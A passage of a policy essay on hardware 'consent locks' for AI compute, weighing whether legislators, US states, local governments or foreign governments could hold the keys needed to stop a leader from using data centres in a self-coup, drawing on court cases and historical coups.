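In the United States, a law that gave members of Congress keys would probably reach the courts long before any self-coup. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. The attorney general had let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had overturned that decision by its own vote, as the law then allowed. The Court held that when Congress changes the legal rights of people outside it, both houses must pass the measure and send it to the president. It accepted that the one-house veto might be useful, but ruled that this did not make it constitutional.

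Refusing to renew a data centre's licence would change its owner's rights in much the same way, so the president would also have to be able to sign or veto the refusal, which defeats the purpose of having a check on the president.

Giving legislators keys in a personal capacity does not get round this. In 1986 Congress handed two Washington airports to a new regional authority, on condition that nine members of Congress could veto its decisions. The law said these members were acting "in their individual capacities", but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the arrangement down in *Airports Auth. v. Citizens for Noise Abatement* (1991) because they were still acting as agents of Congress. The people who sued lived under the flight paths, so the owner of a locked data centre could presumably sue too.

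Giving the key to an official in one of Congress's own agencies also looks doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general could not order budget cuts, because Congress could remove him and he would be carrying out the law.

Some lawyers think national security is different. The Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) records a debate at a 1985 conference over a proposed law that would have barred the president from using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war unless Congress had declared war or a committee of its leaders had approved by majority vote. Allan Ides thought the law was constitutional because Congress would be banning first use and giving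 a committee the power to lift the ban. Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, argued that *Chadha* did not reach many areas of foreign policy in which Congress and the president share power. John Norton Moore replied that the law would interfere with the president's authority as commander-in-chief. Stephen Carter thought Congress could stop a conflict that had begun, even by a vote of one house, but could not give that power to a committee.

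Their debate is the closest American precedent for giving a legislator a key. It suggests that Tiefer's argument helps most with military compute, where Moore's objection is also strongest. The commander-in-chief objection is weaker for commercial data centres, but *Chadha* applies fully to them.

### Designs that might survive in court

Congress can require the executive to report a planned action and then wait. The Supreme Court has approved of such delays, and the Congressional Research Service gives 45 days as an example. A waiting period is too slow to stop compute on the night of a self-coup, but it could protect the list of keyholders. A president who wanted to replace five of them would have to announce it and wait. The chips could enforce the delay by rejecting any new key until the period ended.

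Two appeals courts have also let a legislative officer pause executive action. The comptroller general can hold up a government contract while he considers a losing bidder's complaint. The courts upheld this power partly because the pause was short and the executive could override it for compelling reasons. A leader carrying out a self-coup would use the override at once.

Approval by ordinary legislation looks more promising. Congress could forbid the government to run the most powerful models except during periods approved by joint resolution. Both houses pass a joint resolution and the president signs it, so it follows the procedure that *Chadha* requires. If soldiers closed Congress, it could not renew the permission, which would expire. Critics of similar proposals for regulations object that one house could block the executive by not voting. Defenders answer that Congress is always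 free not to pass a law. No court has settled the point, but the argument for the design seems stronger if the government has no standing authority to run the models.

Someone would still have to send the chips confirmation that the resolution had passed. A clerk who only certified that fact would be exercising less judgement than the comptroller general did over the budget, which might be enough to distinguish the cases, but the clerk's key would become a target for theft. The interval between resolutions would also have to be long, since Congress would struggle to pass even a fast-tracked one every month. If the resolution covered private data centres too, a president could veto it to shut down everyone else's compute, so it would be safer to apply it only to the government's.

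The law should also say what happens if judges strike down the legislators' keys. Courts have generally removed unconstitutional vetoes and left the rest of the law in place, which could leave the executive with the power to license compute and nobody able to block him. Under the airport law, if a court order stopped the members of Congress from acting, the authority could not make any decision that needed their review. A compute law could similarly end the executive's licensing power if the keys are struck down.

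A company might avoid the constitutional objection by voluntarily choosing its own keyholders. It could contract with retired legislators and judges to hold keys personally, and *Chadha* would probably not apply because Congress would not have delegated any power. But a company that can appoint keyholders by contract can usually also dismiss them, and the president could press it to do so before he moved against Congress.

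## Can states, provinces and cities hold keys the centre cannot take?

Regional and local governments can hold such keys if the central government has no lawful way to dismiss them or act without them, but few regional governments are in that position. Presidents in Peru, Tunisia and Russia replaced elected local bodies by decree, and India's central government removed a state government under the constitution. American states are much safer from dismissal, but the federal government could override the state law requiring their signatures.

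### Why a governor looks like a good keyholder

Unlike a suspended legislator, a governor has a police force, a staff that the president doesn't pay, and an office that may be a thousand kilometres from the capital. Voters choose governors in separate elections, often to oppose the party that runs the country. Soldiers would have to make arrests in five cities to silence five governors, whereas they can shut a parliament by surrounding one building.

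The data centre may also be in the governor's state. If soldiers unplugged its network cable, state police could deliver a stop order in person or protect the engineers who cut the power.

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) call American states the only effective policy lever against AI companies' growing power, because Congress has done so little. They mean ordinary regulation, and they attribute the states' strength to speed and closeness to residents rather than "size and force". In a self-coup, a keyholder might also need some force.

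### Peru's regions lasted twelve days

Fujimori closed Peru's Congress on 5 April 1992 and dissolved its regional governments on 17 April. According to Ochoa Cardich's *La regionalización en el régimen constitucional peruano*, Decree Law 25432 gave each region a transitional council of seven members, all chosen by the president. If the regions had held office-bound keys, Fujimori would have controlled all of them within twelve days. A 30-day licence would have had only a 40% chance of coming up for renewal before then.

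The regions had little to resist with. They were less than two years old, about 90% of their money came from the central government, and the president could veto their laws.

The transitional councils were still in place at the end of the decade. Planas recounts in *Algo se mueve en la República autocrática* that the government promised regional elections for November 1992, and that the new constitution then set a deadline of 1995. The elections had still not taken place by mid-1999. If a lock had frozen the regional keys until the next regional election, they would have stayed frozen for more than seven years.

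In 1998 the government also raised the number of councils from 11 to 23. The law that did this, as published by Peru's Congreso de la República, gives each council technical, budgetary and administrative autonomy but also makes it a body of the Ministry of the Presidency. If every region had held a key, a president with the power to redraw regions could have added twelve keyholders without removing any existing ones. The list of keyholders should therefore name specific places, and the centre shouldn't be able to add to it.

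Peru's cities did better. Ochoa Cardich notes that they depended much less on the national treasury, and the elected mayors of Lima and Cusco were still in office in January 1994, when people were discussing both as possible presidential candidates. But on 31 December 1993 the government had issued Legislative Decree 776, which sharply cut the income of provincial municipalities. Instituto de Estudios Peruanos' *Argumentos* (1994) reports that even media close to the government saw the decree as an attack on potential challengers. The government replied that it was moving money to neglected district councils, but the institute found this unconvincing.

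A budget cut does not transfer a key, so the mayors could have kept refusing to sign, though perhaps with less money for guards and secure equipment. A key the mayors held jointly would have been riskier. The national association of municipalities opposed the decree in 1994, but by 1999 Planas listed it among the bodies the government had captured.

### Tunisia's councils lasted nineteen months

Saied left Tunisia's elected municipal councils in place for 19 months after he suspended parliament, then dissolved them in March 2023. He had called them "states within a state", according to The North Africa Post's *Tunisia*. The Tunisian watchdog Al Bawsala noted in *March 8th decrees* (2023) that the councils had only two or three months left to serve, and took the timing as a sign that Saied meant to use his exceptional powers to the end.

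When Tunisia's President Saied dissolved the municipal councils, civil servants took over under the supervision of regional governors (Africanews, *Tunisian president dissolves municipal councils months before elections*, 2023). Any keys tied to council office would have passed to those civil servants. International IDEA expected local elections by late October (*Tunisia*, 2023), but Arbi's *Tunisia's 2023 local elections* (2023) describes how Saied later chose 24 December, overriding a date from the electoral commission. He had also rewritten the voting rules, so even the next elected keyholders would have won their seats under his rules.

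Nineteen months is a long time for a consent lock. The opposition party Ennahda ran about a third of the councils. If each council had held a key and renewal had required three-quarters of them to sign, Ennahda's councils alone could have stopped the compute by refusing.

Councils that hold keys can't count on lasting 19 months, though. Saied could wait to dissolve Tunisia's councils because they weren't stopping him from doing anything. If they had held keys, he would have had a reason to dissolve them in the first week.

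### Lawful dismissal in India and decrees in Russia

Article 356 of India's constitution lets the central government remove a state government and take over the state if it judges that the state can no longer be governed constitutionally. On 31 January 1976, seven months into Indira Gandhi's Emergency, it used that article to dismiss the opposition-run government of Tamil Nadu, and then ruled the state through a governor it had appointed. Keyholders elsewhere who were waiting for a clear breach of the constitution would have had trouble finding one in the dismissal itself. In 1994 India's Supreme Court held in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* that judges can review such dismissals, which makes the power harder to abuse but doesn't abolish it.

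In Russia, many regional councils condemned President Boris Yeltsin's decree of 21 September 1993 dissolving the national parliament, but this did not stop him. Tanks shelled the parliament building on 4 October. Five days later Yeltsin ordered elections for new regional councils and moved much of the old councils' authority to the regional governors' administrations. He had appointed most of the governors. A key held by a Russian region could therefore have been a strong check on Yeltsin or no check at all, depending on whether the council or the governor held it.

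### South Korea's provinces on the night of 3 December 2024

South Korean local governments had only a few hours to decide how to respond to martial law. Asia Economy's *Nationwide Local Governments Tense Over Martial Law Declaration* reports that the interior ministry was said to have ordered government offices nationwide to close. Kim Dong-yeon, the governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, said he firmly rejected the request to close his. The city of Incheon received the instruction but didn't carry it out, while some other local governments shut their doors. The ministry later said it had asked only for strict control of access and had then sent a message exempting local offices.

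It is still unclear which local governments obeyed the order to close their buildings. By September 2025 a special prosecutor was checking whether six of them, including Incheon, had closed on orders that came down from the prime minister, according to Financial News' *Did They Cooperate or Sympathize with the Rebellion* (2025). The prosecutor's team suspected Seoul and Busan of closing about 40 minutes before the ministry's order went out, which both cities deny. Kim (2026), in *Special Prosecutor Team Clears Jeonbuk Governor Kim Gwan-young*, reports that another special prosecutor investigated the governor of Jeonbuk province over similar allegations and found too little evidence to indict him.

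A closed office doesn't prove that its governor was cooperating. Jeju province shut its building for a time, and a provincial official said the emergency manual requires this automatically, according to Asia Economy's *Controversy Over Jeju Provincial Office Closure During December 3 Martial Law*. A member of the local defence council thought closing might also have been a sensible way to keep soldiers out. The manual is the worrying part for a compute lock, because if a duty officer signs renewals only because a checklist requires it, whoever writes the checklist controls the key.

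The law would also have favoured the army if martial law had lasted longer. Under martial law, the commander of the marine brigade on Jeju takes charge of the island's administration, courts and security. *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* (Park, 2024) banned the activities of the National Assembly and local assemblies. That clause does not mention governors or mayors, so a governor would have had a slightly better legal argument for continuing to sign or refuse. Martial law ended after about six hours, so we don't know what would have happened to Gyeonggi's governor the next day.

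At least some local leaders decided quickly enough for a stop switch to be useful. Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, a member of Yoon's own party, publicly opposed martial law at 12:23 am, 39 minutes before the Assembly voted against it.

### Dissolving, funding and commanding

| Body | What the centre used | Time from the start of the crisis | Who would have received an office-bound key |
|---|---|---|---|
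| **Peru's regional governments** | Dissolution by decree | 12 days | Councils that the president appointed |
| **Peru's provincial cities** | A cut in revenue | Nearly 21 months | Nobody new, as the mayors stayed |
| **Tunisia's municipal councils** | Dissolution by decree | 19 months | Civil servants under regional governors |
| **Tamil Nadu's government** | Dismissal under the constitution | 7 months | A governor whom the centre appointed |
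| **Russia's regional councils** | New elections and a transfer of powers, by decree | 18 days | Regional administrations, mostly under Yeltsin's appointees |
| **South Korea's local governments** | Instructions to close offices | The same night | Nobody new, though a military commander could claim authority |

Voters had elected all of these bodies or their leaders, and most sat far from the capital, but neither fact protected them much. Their safety depended more on whether the centre could dissolve them, cut their funding or give them orders, and above all on whether it could choose their replacements. In Peru, an unlawful decree worked as well as a lawful power, and the new councils took over and stayed. But lawful powers help a president by giving nervous officials a reason to go along.

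Six examples can't show which of the three powers is worst, but dissolution looks by far the most dangerous to a lock because it can give the president a working key. Cutting off money or closing an office mostly makes a key harder to use, and under a consent lock an unused key counts as a refusal.

### What Washington can and cannot do to a state

The United States hosts more frontier compute than any other country, and its states are unusually hard to dissolve. The US Constitution doesn't let a president dismiss or appoint a governor. If federal agents arrested a governor, state law would decide who acted in the governor's place, usually the lieutenant governor, and an office-bound key could pass to that person. Office-bound keys are weak when the president fills the office, but for governors they might be better than personal keys, which a successor would not inherit.

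The president can't lawfully order a governor to sign, either. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government may not make state officials carry out a federal programme.

Washington's strongest power is to remove the need for a state's approval. If a state law required the governor's approval before a data centre could run, Congress could override that law, and the data centre could then legally run without the governor's approval.

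In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states and cities enforcing nearly any rule aimed at AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how the ban's supporters shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republicans in Congress tried again that November through the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but courts can block them. According to Asterisk, the administration is still trying to override state AI laws on a large scale, partly by making federal infrastructure money depend on how a state regulates AI.

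The drafts usually exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that don't single out AI. LawAI thinks California's transparency law for frontier AI would probably not qualify, and a law requiring locks on AI chips seems even less likely to. A state might do better with a rule that let it disconnect any very large user of electricity in an emergency. But LawAI says nobody knows how judges would treat a law that doesn't mention AI but mainly affects AI companies.

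States have firmer authority over land and electricity, and every data centre needs both. They have a general "police power" to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, they also regulate retail sales of electricity and transmission within their borders, while the federal government regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. A state could try to require its approval before a large data centre connects to the grid.

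There are ways round this. The same Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, and others could move to federal land, where state law has much less reach. LawAI, which is generally sympathetic to the states, accepts that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, where the federal claim is strongest.

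These legal routes matter most before a self-coup. A president who has just closed Congress can't ask it to pass a law overriding the states, and if the chips check for the governors' signatures, a decree won't change what they accept. The states' keys would therefore be most secure if Congress had required them and engineers had built them into the hardware, so the states would need Washington's help to get them.

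### Who controls the soldiers at the gate

A governor normally commands the state's National Guard, but the president can call it into federal service. In June 2025 Trump took control of about 4,000 members of California's Guard over the governor's objection, and an appeals court let him keep control of them while the lawsuit continued.

The courts were less accommodating in Illinois. Trump took control of Guard troops there in early October 2025, and a district judge blocked the deployment within a week. On 23 December, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court declined to lift the block. It thought the statute he had relied on probably applied only where the regular military could lawfully enforce the law, and the government had not shown that it could do so in Illinois. The order was provisional and left the president free to try the Insurrection Act, an older law that gives him wider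 power to use troops inside the country.

If licences are short-term, a judge who can act within a week can make a difference, provided the executive obeys. If the executive refuses, state police would face federal troops at the data centre and would probably lose, or sensibly decline to fight. Governors should therefore have keys that work without anyone having to hold the building, as a consent lock would give them.

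### Governors who side with the president

Some governors will want to help the centre. Texas's governor agreed to send Texas National Guard members to Illinois for the 2025 deployment, although the governor of Illinois objected.

Suppose seven states hold keys, five must sign to keep the compute running, and the president's party governs four. During a self-coup, each of those four governors has a 90% chance of signing for him, and each of the other three has a 20% chance. These figures are invented, and the example assumes the governors decide independently. The president then gets his five signatures about 35% of the time, because he usually needs only one opposition governor to give way.

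Requiring six signatures would cut that to 7% but would cause more accidental stoppages. Keeping the threshold at five but requiring at least two signatures from opposition-governed states would cut it to 10%. Two opposition governors could then stop the compute by themselves, and someone would have to certify which party governed each state.

Party is an imperfect guide to what a governor will do. Seoul's mayor opposed a president from his own party within two hours. Sanders and Schneier report that 17 Republican governors signed a letter against the proposed ban on state AI laws, which many Republicans in Congress supported. But defending a state's powers in a letter is much easier than defying a president who has soldiers in the streets, so the letter is weak evidence of how those 17 would act then.

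### State offices against national spies

A national intelligence service would badly outmatch a state's computer security staff, and it could start looking for the keys months before the self-coup. Asterisk notes that most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI products sold in their states, and suggests a federally funded network of experts at the Federal Trade Commission to help them. That might suit consumer protection, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the commission's members, so the network would be a poor source of help with protecting keys from the president.

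Governors could keep their keys on devices that never connect to a network and never reveal the key, so a spy would have to steal the device or corrupt the person using it. The threshold also helps, as long as the states don't all buy the same device, because an intelligence service that needs five keys can't act with only two.

### Local vetoes over national defence

A state with a key could interfere with national defence, or threaten to withhold its signature until the federal government funded an unrelated project, such as a bridge. American governors have held a similar veto. From 1952 the president needed a governor's consent to order the state's National Guard to active duty for training. In 1985 the governors of California and Maine refused to let their troops train in Honduras. The next year Congress barred governors from withholding consent because they objected to the location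 or purpose of training abroad, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990).

The precedent is discouraging, because two refusals over a training exercise were enough to bring about the change. But each of those governors could refuse alone, for any reason, on a question of foreign policy. Under a five-of-seven lock, it would take three states to stop the compute, so one governor would find it harder to demand an unrelated favour, such as a new bridge, in return for consent. The governors could also publicly agree to refuse only in defined circumstances, such as when soldiers are keeping Congress from meeting. Congress would have less reason to take away a power that protected it.

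If the country were really attacked, three mistaken governors could still deprive the armed forces of AI they needed. Exempting military data centres would remove most of that danger, but would also give a president planning a self-coup a reason to build more of them.

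## Can foreign governments and institutions hold the keys?

Foreign governments can hold keys that an executive cannot cancel by decree or obtain by arresting someone. Foreign banks have similarly kept money from disputed rulers for years, but those banks held the assets themselves. If the chips are in the executive's country and only the keys are abroad, the arrangement works only if the hardware withstands his engineers and the foreign keyholders want to refuse him.

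### Nine founders with a share each

The most specific proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

A group of mostly democratic countries would build AGI together and agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's compute would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project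 would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and give every founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

These proposed safeguards are meant for a case in which the US takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. A president carrying out a self-coup might do the same, with Congress rather than the allies as the main target.

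Two-thirds of the nine founders is six, so a US president would need five other founders to decrypt a model, and any four founders could stop him by refusing. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the US, so the other founders could also decrypt a model without American consent.

The project's voting rules would forbid six allies from decrypting a model without the US. The US would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would have 15% in total. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the approval of two-thirds of the founders. Six allies who decrypted a model anyway would be breaking the treaty, but the encryption would not prevent it. After a self-coup in Washington, they could keep using the model on their half of the compute.

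South Korea's place on the list shows a weakness in the proposal. Forethought would give access to each country's leadership, so on the night of 3 December 2024 President Yoon would presumably have controlled South Korea's part. One part of nine could not have decrypted anything, but the proposal doesn't specify how many leaders must agree to use a kill switch. If one is enough, Yoon could have shut down data centres in eight other countries. A founding country could reduce this risk by giving its access to someone other than the head of government, perhaps the speaker of its parliament.

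### Models already running on American soil

A chip has to decrypt a model to run it. Once six founders had approved a deployment under the two-thirds rule, working copies would be running in American data centres. That approval would not expire, so soldiers who took over the buildings could keep the copies running without another signature. The proposed secret sharing would also leave the full key in one place once it was rebuilt.

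Engineers could narrow this gap by decrypting the weights only inside sealed chips that need regularly renewed licences, though such hardware is still mostly theoretical. Six founders would then have to reapprove the model each time the licences expired, perhaps daily.

Until then, the allies would depend on the kill switches. These should work well outside the US, because the host government can send someone to cut the power. They would probably be less reliable inside the US, where a stop order would have to reach a building occupied by the president's soldiers.

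The American half would also be large. The author wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If the project's total compute grew in proportion, half of it would be 1.5 to 5 times what the largest developer would have had without the project. The author accepts that centralising development could lead to abuses of power, and a president seizing the American half would be a clear example. That president would have no domestic rival, because the project would have ended frontier training elsewhere.

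The US might not accept foreign kill switches. The author suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If each founder's share of the chips matched its proposed share of the votes, the eight allies could together destroy 15% of the chips, which would do little to slow a president.

### Allies who can only walk out

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership that the US government would find easier to accept. The US, its allies and leading companies would share the cost of the largest training runs. All the clusters would be in the US and protected by its security agencies. The US government would make the decisions, and the allies would have at most a right to be consulted.

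The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, so allies have leverage because they can cut off supplies. But even if they did so the day after a self-coup, the executive could probably continue frontier development for three or four years on the chips he already had.

Belfield ranks this partnership as less prone to misuse than a project run by companies or by one government. The reasons mostly concern the period before any coup. Partners would expect to know when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, so a president would find it harder to prepare a secret model. Belfield also discusses chips that stop working unless another party keeps signing certificates for them, but as part of a separate agreement to keep advanced chips away from countries that don't regulate AI. Allies who signed those certificates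 for American chips could stop the chips by refusing to sign, which is a much greater power than the right to leave the partnership.

Both proposals draw on Intelsat, the organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

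That was a sensible way to keep satellite launches going. But if a compute lock had a similar clause, an executive would know how long he had to hold out before he needed fewer allies.

### Vetoes between rival states

Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding licences. They don't expect anyone to use this veto often. It is meant to give countries that are falling behind some leverage over the countries in the lead. They also make a point that applies directly to self-coups: if a country's military consists largely of AI, whoever controls the AI effectively controls the country, so guarantees built into the hardware could help keep the military under democratic control.

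Their safeguards against abuse are better suited to rivalry between states than to a president who threatens his own country. In one version, any one of several major states could license a device, so a president could license his own chips. A lock against self-coups would have to prevent the home government from keeping its compute running on its own.

Major states are unlikely to volunteer for that. Aarne and Petrie expect each to demand its own veto over rule changes, because the others could outvote it under supermajority voting.

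Their calculation of whether states would keep such an agreement also looks less reassuring when applied to a usurper. They model a race between two blocs and treat cooperation as worth 1. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a slightly higher risk of catastrophe would make cooperation better. A president who expects to lose office and perhaps go to prison might value winning at 3. Breaking the agreement would then be worth about 2, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be above 55% to deter him.

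Foreign keyholders have reason to worry that a chip designed in the executive's country contains a secret way round the lock, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest a safeguard that would transfer well here, which is to fit each device with two security processors made by different blocs and lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. An executive who had forced the domestic manufacturer to cooperate would still have to defeat the foreign processor.

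### Pressure on Peru and Guatemala

In the early 1990s, foreign governments did not control access to compute, but they could withhold aid and trade. After President Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, the US suspended most of its aid and the Organization of American States pressed him to restore elected government. He agreed to elections for a new congress, which were held that November. The pressure probably brought the elections forward, but they still took more than seven months and produced a legislature that suited him. If foreign governments had controlled a compute licence that needed daily renewal, they could have refused to renew it on any of the more than 200 days in between.

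Pressure seems to have worked faster in Guatemala in 1993. The US suspended aid and threatened to withdraw trade preferences, and President Serrano was out of office within a week. Exporters had a lot to lose, which may help explain why business leaders backed the court that had ruled against him. But the army and the public turned against Serrano in the same few days, so nobody can say how much the trade threat contributed.

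In both countries, foreigners could put pressure on the president to stop, but they then had to wait for him, or for people around him, to give in. A custodian who holds the keys can act without waiting for that decision.

### Reserves in New York and gold in London

Myanmar's coup in February 2021 was a military coup rather than a self-coup, but it tested a foreign custodian within days. The army installed its own central bank governor, and the new authorities then reportedly tried to move about $1 billion that the central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American officials blocked the transfer. The army had in effect taken an office-bound key, but the key didn't work because the custodian would not act on the governor's instructions.

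The dispute over Venezuela's gold has lasted much longer. Venezuela keeps 31 tonnes at the Bank of England. In 2018 the Bank declined a request to withdraw some of it, citing anti-money-laundering rules, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Several news agencies claimed that US authorities had asked the Bank to withhold the gold, according to Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say*. The Bank would not comment on a customer's affairs.

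Nicolás Maduro and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó then both claimed Venezuela's presidency, and each appointed a board to run the central bank. Each board claimed the sole right to give instructions about the gold, which was worth about $1.95 billion. The dispute reached the UK Supreme Court in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021).

Venezuela's highest court had ruled that the law behind Guaidó's appointments was void. But British judges follow their government's decision about whom to recognise as a foreign head of state, so that the country speaks with "one voice". Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) says the Court of Appeal refused to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings because they treated Maduro as president at a time when Britain recognised Guaidó. Britain stopped recognising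 Guaidó in January 2023, but Conventus Law reports that the court applied the change only from then on, so his earlier appointments to the board stood.

A foreign keyholder could help a country whose executive has captured the judges, because it can ignore his courts if they declare that he is entitled to its signature. But somebody abroad then decides who the lawful government is, and that decision follows foreign policy. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in January 2026 that the Bank of England made its own decisions about Venezuela's gold. According to WWBL, she also wanted to maintain pressure for a transition to democracy.

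The freeze has been hard to end even when Venezuela's two sides agree. After earthquakes in June 2026, the government and parts of the opposition agreed to seek the gold together and spend it on reconstruction (Maturana, *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold*, 2026). The gold was by then worth $4 billion. An opposition negotiator said the money would pass through US Treasury accounts, with oversight of how Venezuela spent it. In October the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, was still demanding the gold (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). Her government raised it again in December with the first British minister to visit in 16 years (MercoPress, *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England*, 2026).

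A foreign key to compute could cause the same trouble. It might lock out a usurper and then still be locking out the elected government that replaced him while foreign ministries decided whom to recognise. The agreement creating the key should therefore specify which events would restore access, such as a certified election or a sitting of the legislature he closed.

| Case | What foreigners controlled | How quickly it worked | What happened to the ruler |
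|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru, 1992** | Aid and diplomatic support | Months | Fujimori held elections and stayed until 2000 |
| **Guatemala, 1993** | Aid and trade preferences | Days, alongside opposition at home | Serrano lost office |
| **Myanmar, 2021** | Money in a New York account | At once | The army kept power without the money |
| **Venezuela, from 2018** | Gold in a London vault | At once | The government carried on without the gold |

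The custodians froze the assets quickly because they only had to do nothing. A keyholder stops a consent lock the same way. But neither freeze removed its targets from power. Losing compute would hurt a ruler more than losing gold if AI did the work of his soldiers and officials, and perhaps less if it didn't.

The gold was also stored in London. If a foreign government or institution holds a key to chips in the executive's own country, the chips themselves are still within his physical reach. Compute in another country is more like the gold, because its host can switch it off without any special hardware.

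### Who would accept a foreign off-switch?

Few governments would want foreigners to have the power to shut down their data centres. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown because it would give so much power to the few countries that produce chips, above all the US. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor.

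Some proposals would go further than a switch. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* recommends putting most frontier compute under an international body while states hold collective off-switches, partly because equal AI capabilities between countries would not prevent one group from taking over within a country. In extreme cases, it would let a single state intervene by itself. But if a foreign government shut down a country's compute, a usurper there could use the shutdown as a pretext for martial law without having to create a foreign threat himself. Prosecutors said Yoon wanted a foreign threat for this purpose.

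A country might find foreign keys more tolerable if the foreign holders could never decide alone whether the compute runs. Suppose a lock needs five of seven signatures and two of the keys are abroad. Stopping the compute takes three refusals, so the two foreign holders can do it only if someone at home also refuses. That person has to stay out of the executive's hands only until the licence expires.

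### A key for one declared purpose

Allies quarrel about tariffs, fishing and defence spending, and a government with a key to an ally's compute would be tempted to use it as leverage. Even an unspoken threat could affect a negotiation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built even though its American ally already provided GPS, and argues that promises of access are never fully credible when one state controls something everyone needs. Governments that distrusted foreign keyholders would probably build unlocked data centres as a reserve, and a self-coup leader could use those.

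The usual reply is to limit the keys to one declared purpose. Aarne and Petrie want any international scheme to deal only with genuine threats to international security, and suggest that states write this limit into their laws or even their constitutions. A self-coup might not count as such a threat, so it would need a separate agreement. The chip also can't enforce a limit on purpose, because it responds the same way to a missing signature whether the keyholder withheld it to defend a parliament or because of a trade dispute over steel.

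Engineers could enforce the purpose indirectly by having the chips ignore the foreign keys in normal times. For example, the speaker and the leader of the opposition could each sign a daily statement that the legislature is free to meet. If either statement was missing for 24 hours, the chips would start to require signatures from abroad as well. As long as both statements kept arriving, a foreign government could not use its key to stop the compute during a trade dispute. An opposition leader who withheld the statement over an ordinary quarrel would stop the compute only if the foreign holders agreed that something was wrong.

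An executive who got both the speaker's and the opposition leader's keys could defeat this safeguard by continuing to send the statements, which would keep the foreign keys inactive. Requiring more signatories would make that harder but cause more false alarms. A false alarm would do fairly little harm, since the foreign holders could simply sign.

### Allies who prefer the usurper

Foreign keyholders might also prefer the leader who carried out the self-coup, since he may be a better customer or a firmer ally than the parliament he closed. The US State Department was willing to vouch for Tunisia's army after the army shut the parliament, which gives little reason to expect that foreign governments would be eager to refuse him.

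Foreign governments are a weaker check on a US president if they depend on the US. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the US for their defence against China. Suppose the nine founders had to renew a licence with six signatures, and a US president carrying out a self-coup supplied the first. If each of the other eight independently had a 30% chance of siding with him (an invented figure), he would get the five more he needed about 6% of the time. If Japan and South Korea felt they had to sign, he would need only three of the remaining six, and his chance would rise to about 26%.

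A smaller country's executive would have less to offer foreign key holders or threaten them with, so foreign keys would probably protect South Korea better than they would protect the US. Designers could also choose holders who don't depend on the country concerned, though a government with no stake in the alliance may be harder to trust in ordinary times. Giving the keys to a foreign bank or court instead of a ministry helps only partly. The Bank of England was formally independent, but control of the gold still depended on whom the British government recognised.

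### Seizing the chips

Foreign-held keys cannot stop an executive who can seize the chips and break the lock. He cannot arrest a keyholder in Ottawa, so he has more reason to attack the hardware in his own country. Foreign governments could respond by refusing repairs, spare parts and new chips, but this would again work slowly.

Putting more compute abroad would leave less for a leader attempting a self-coup to seize at home. But it would also make the country dependent on its hosts in a war, and would give each host's leader a data centre to take over. If half of an international project's chips were in Europe and East Asia, the project's founders would have to guard against self-coups there too.

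## Can keys be spread among ordinary citizens?

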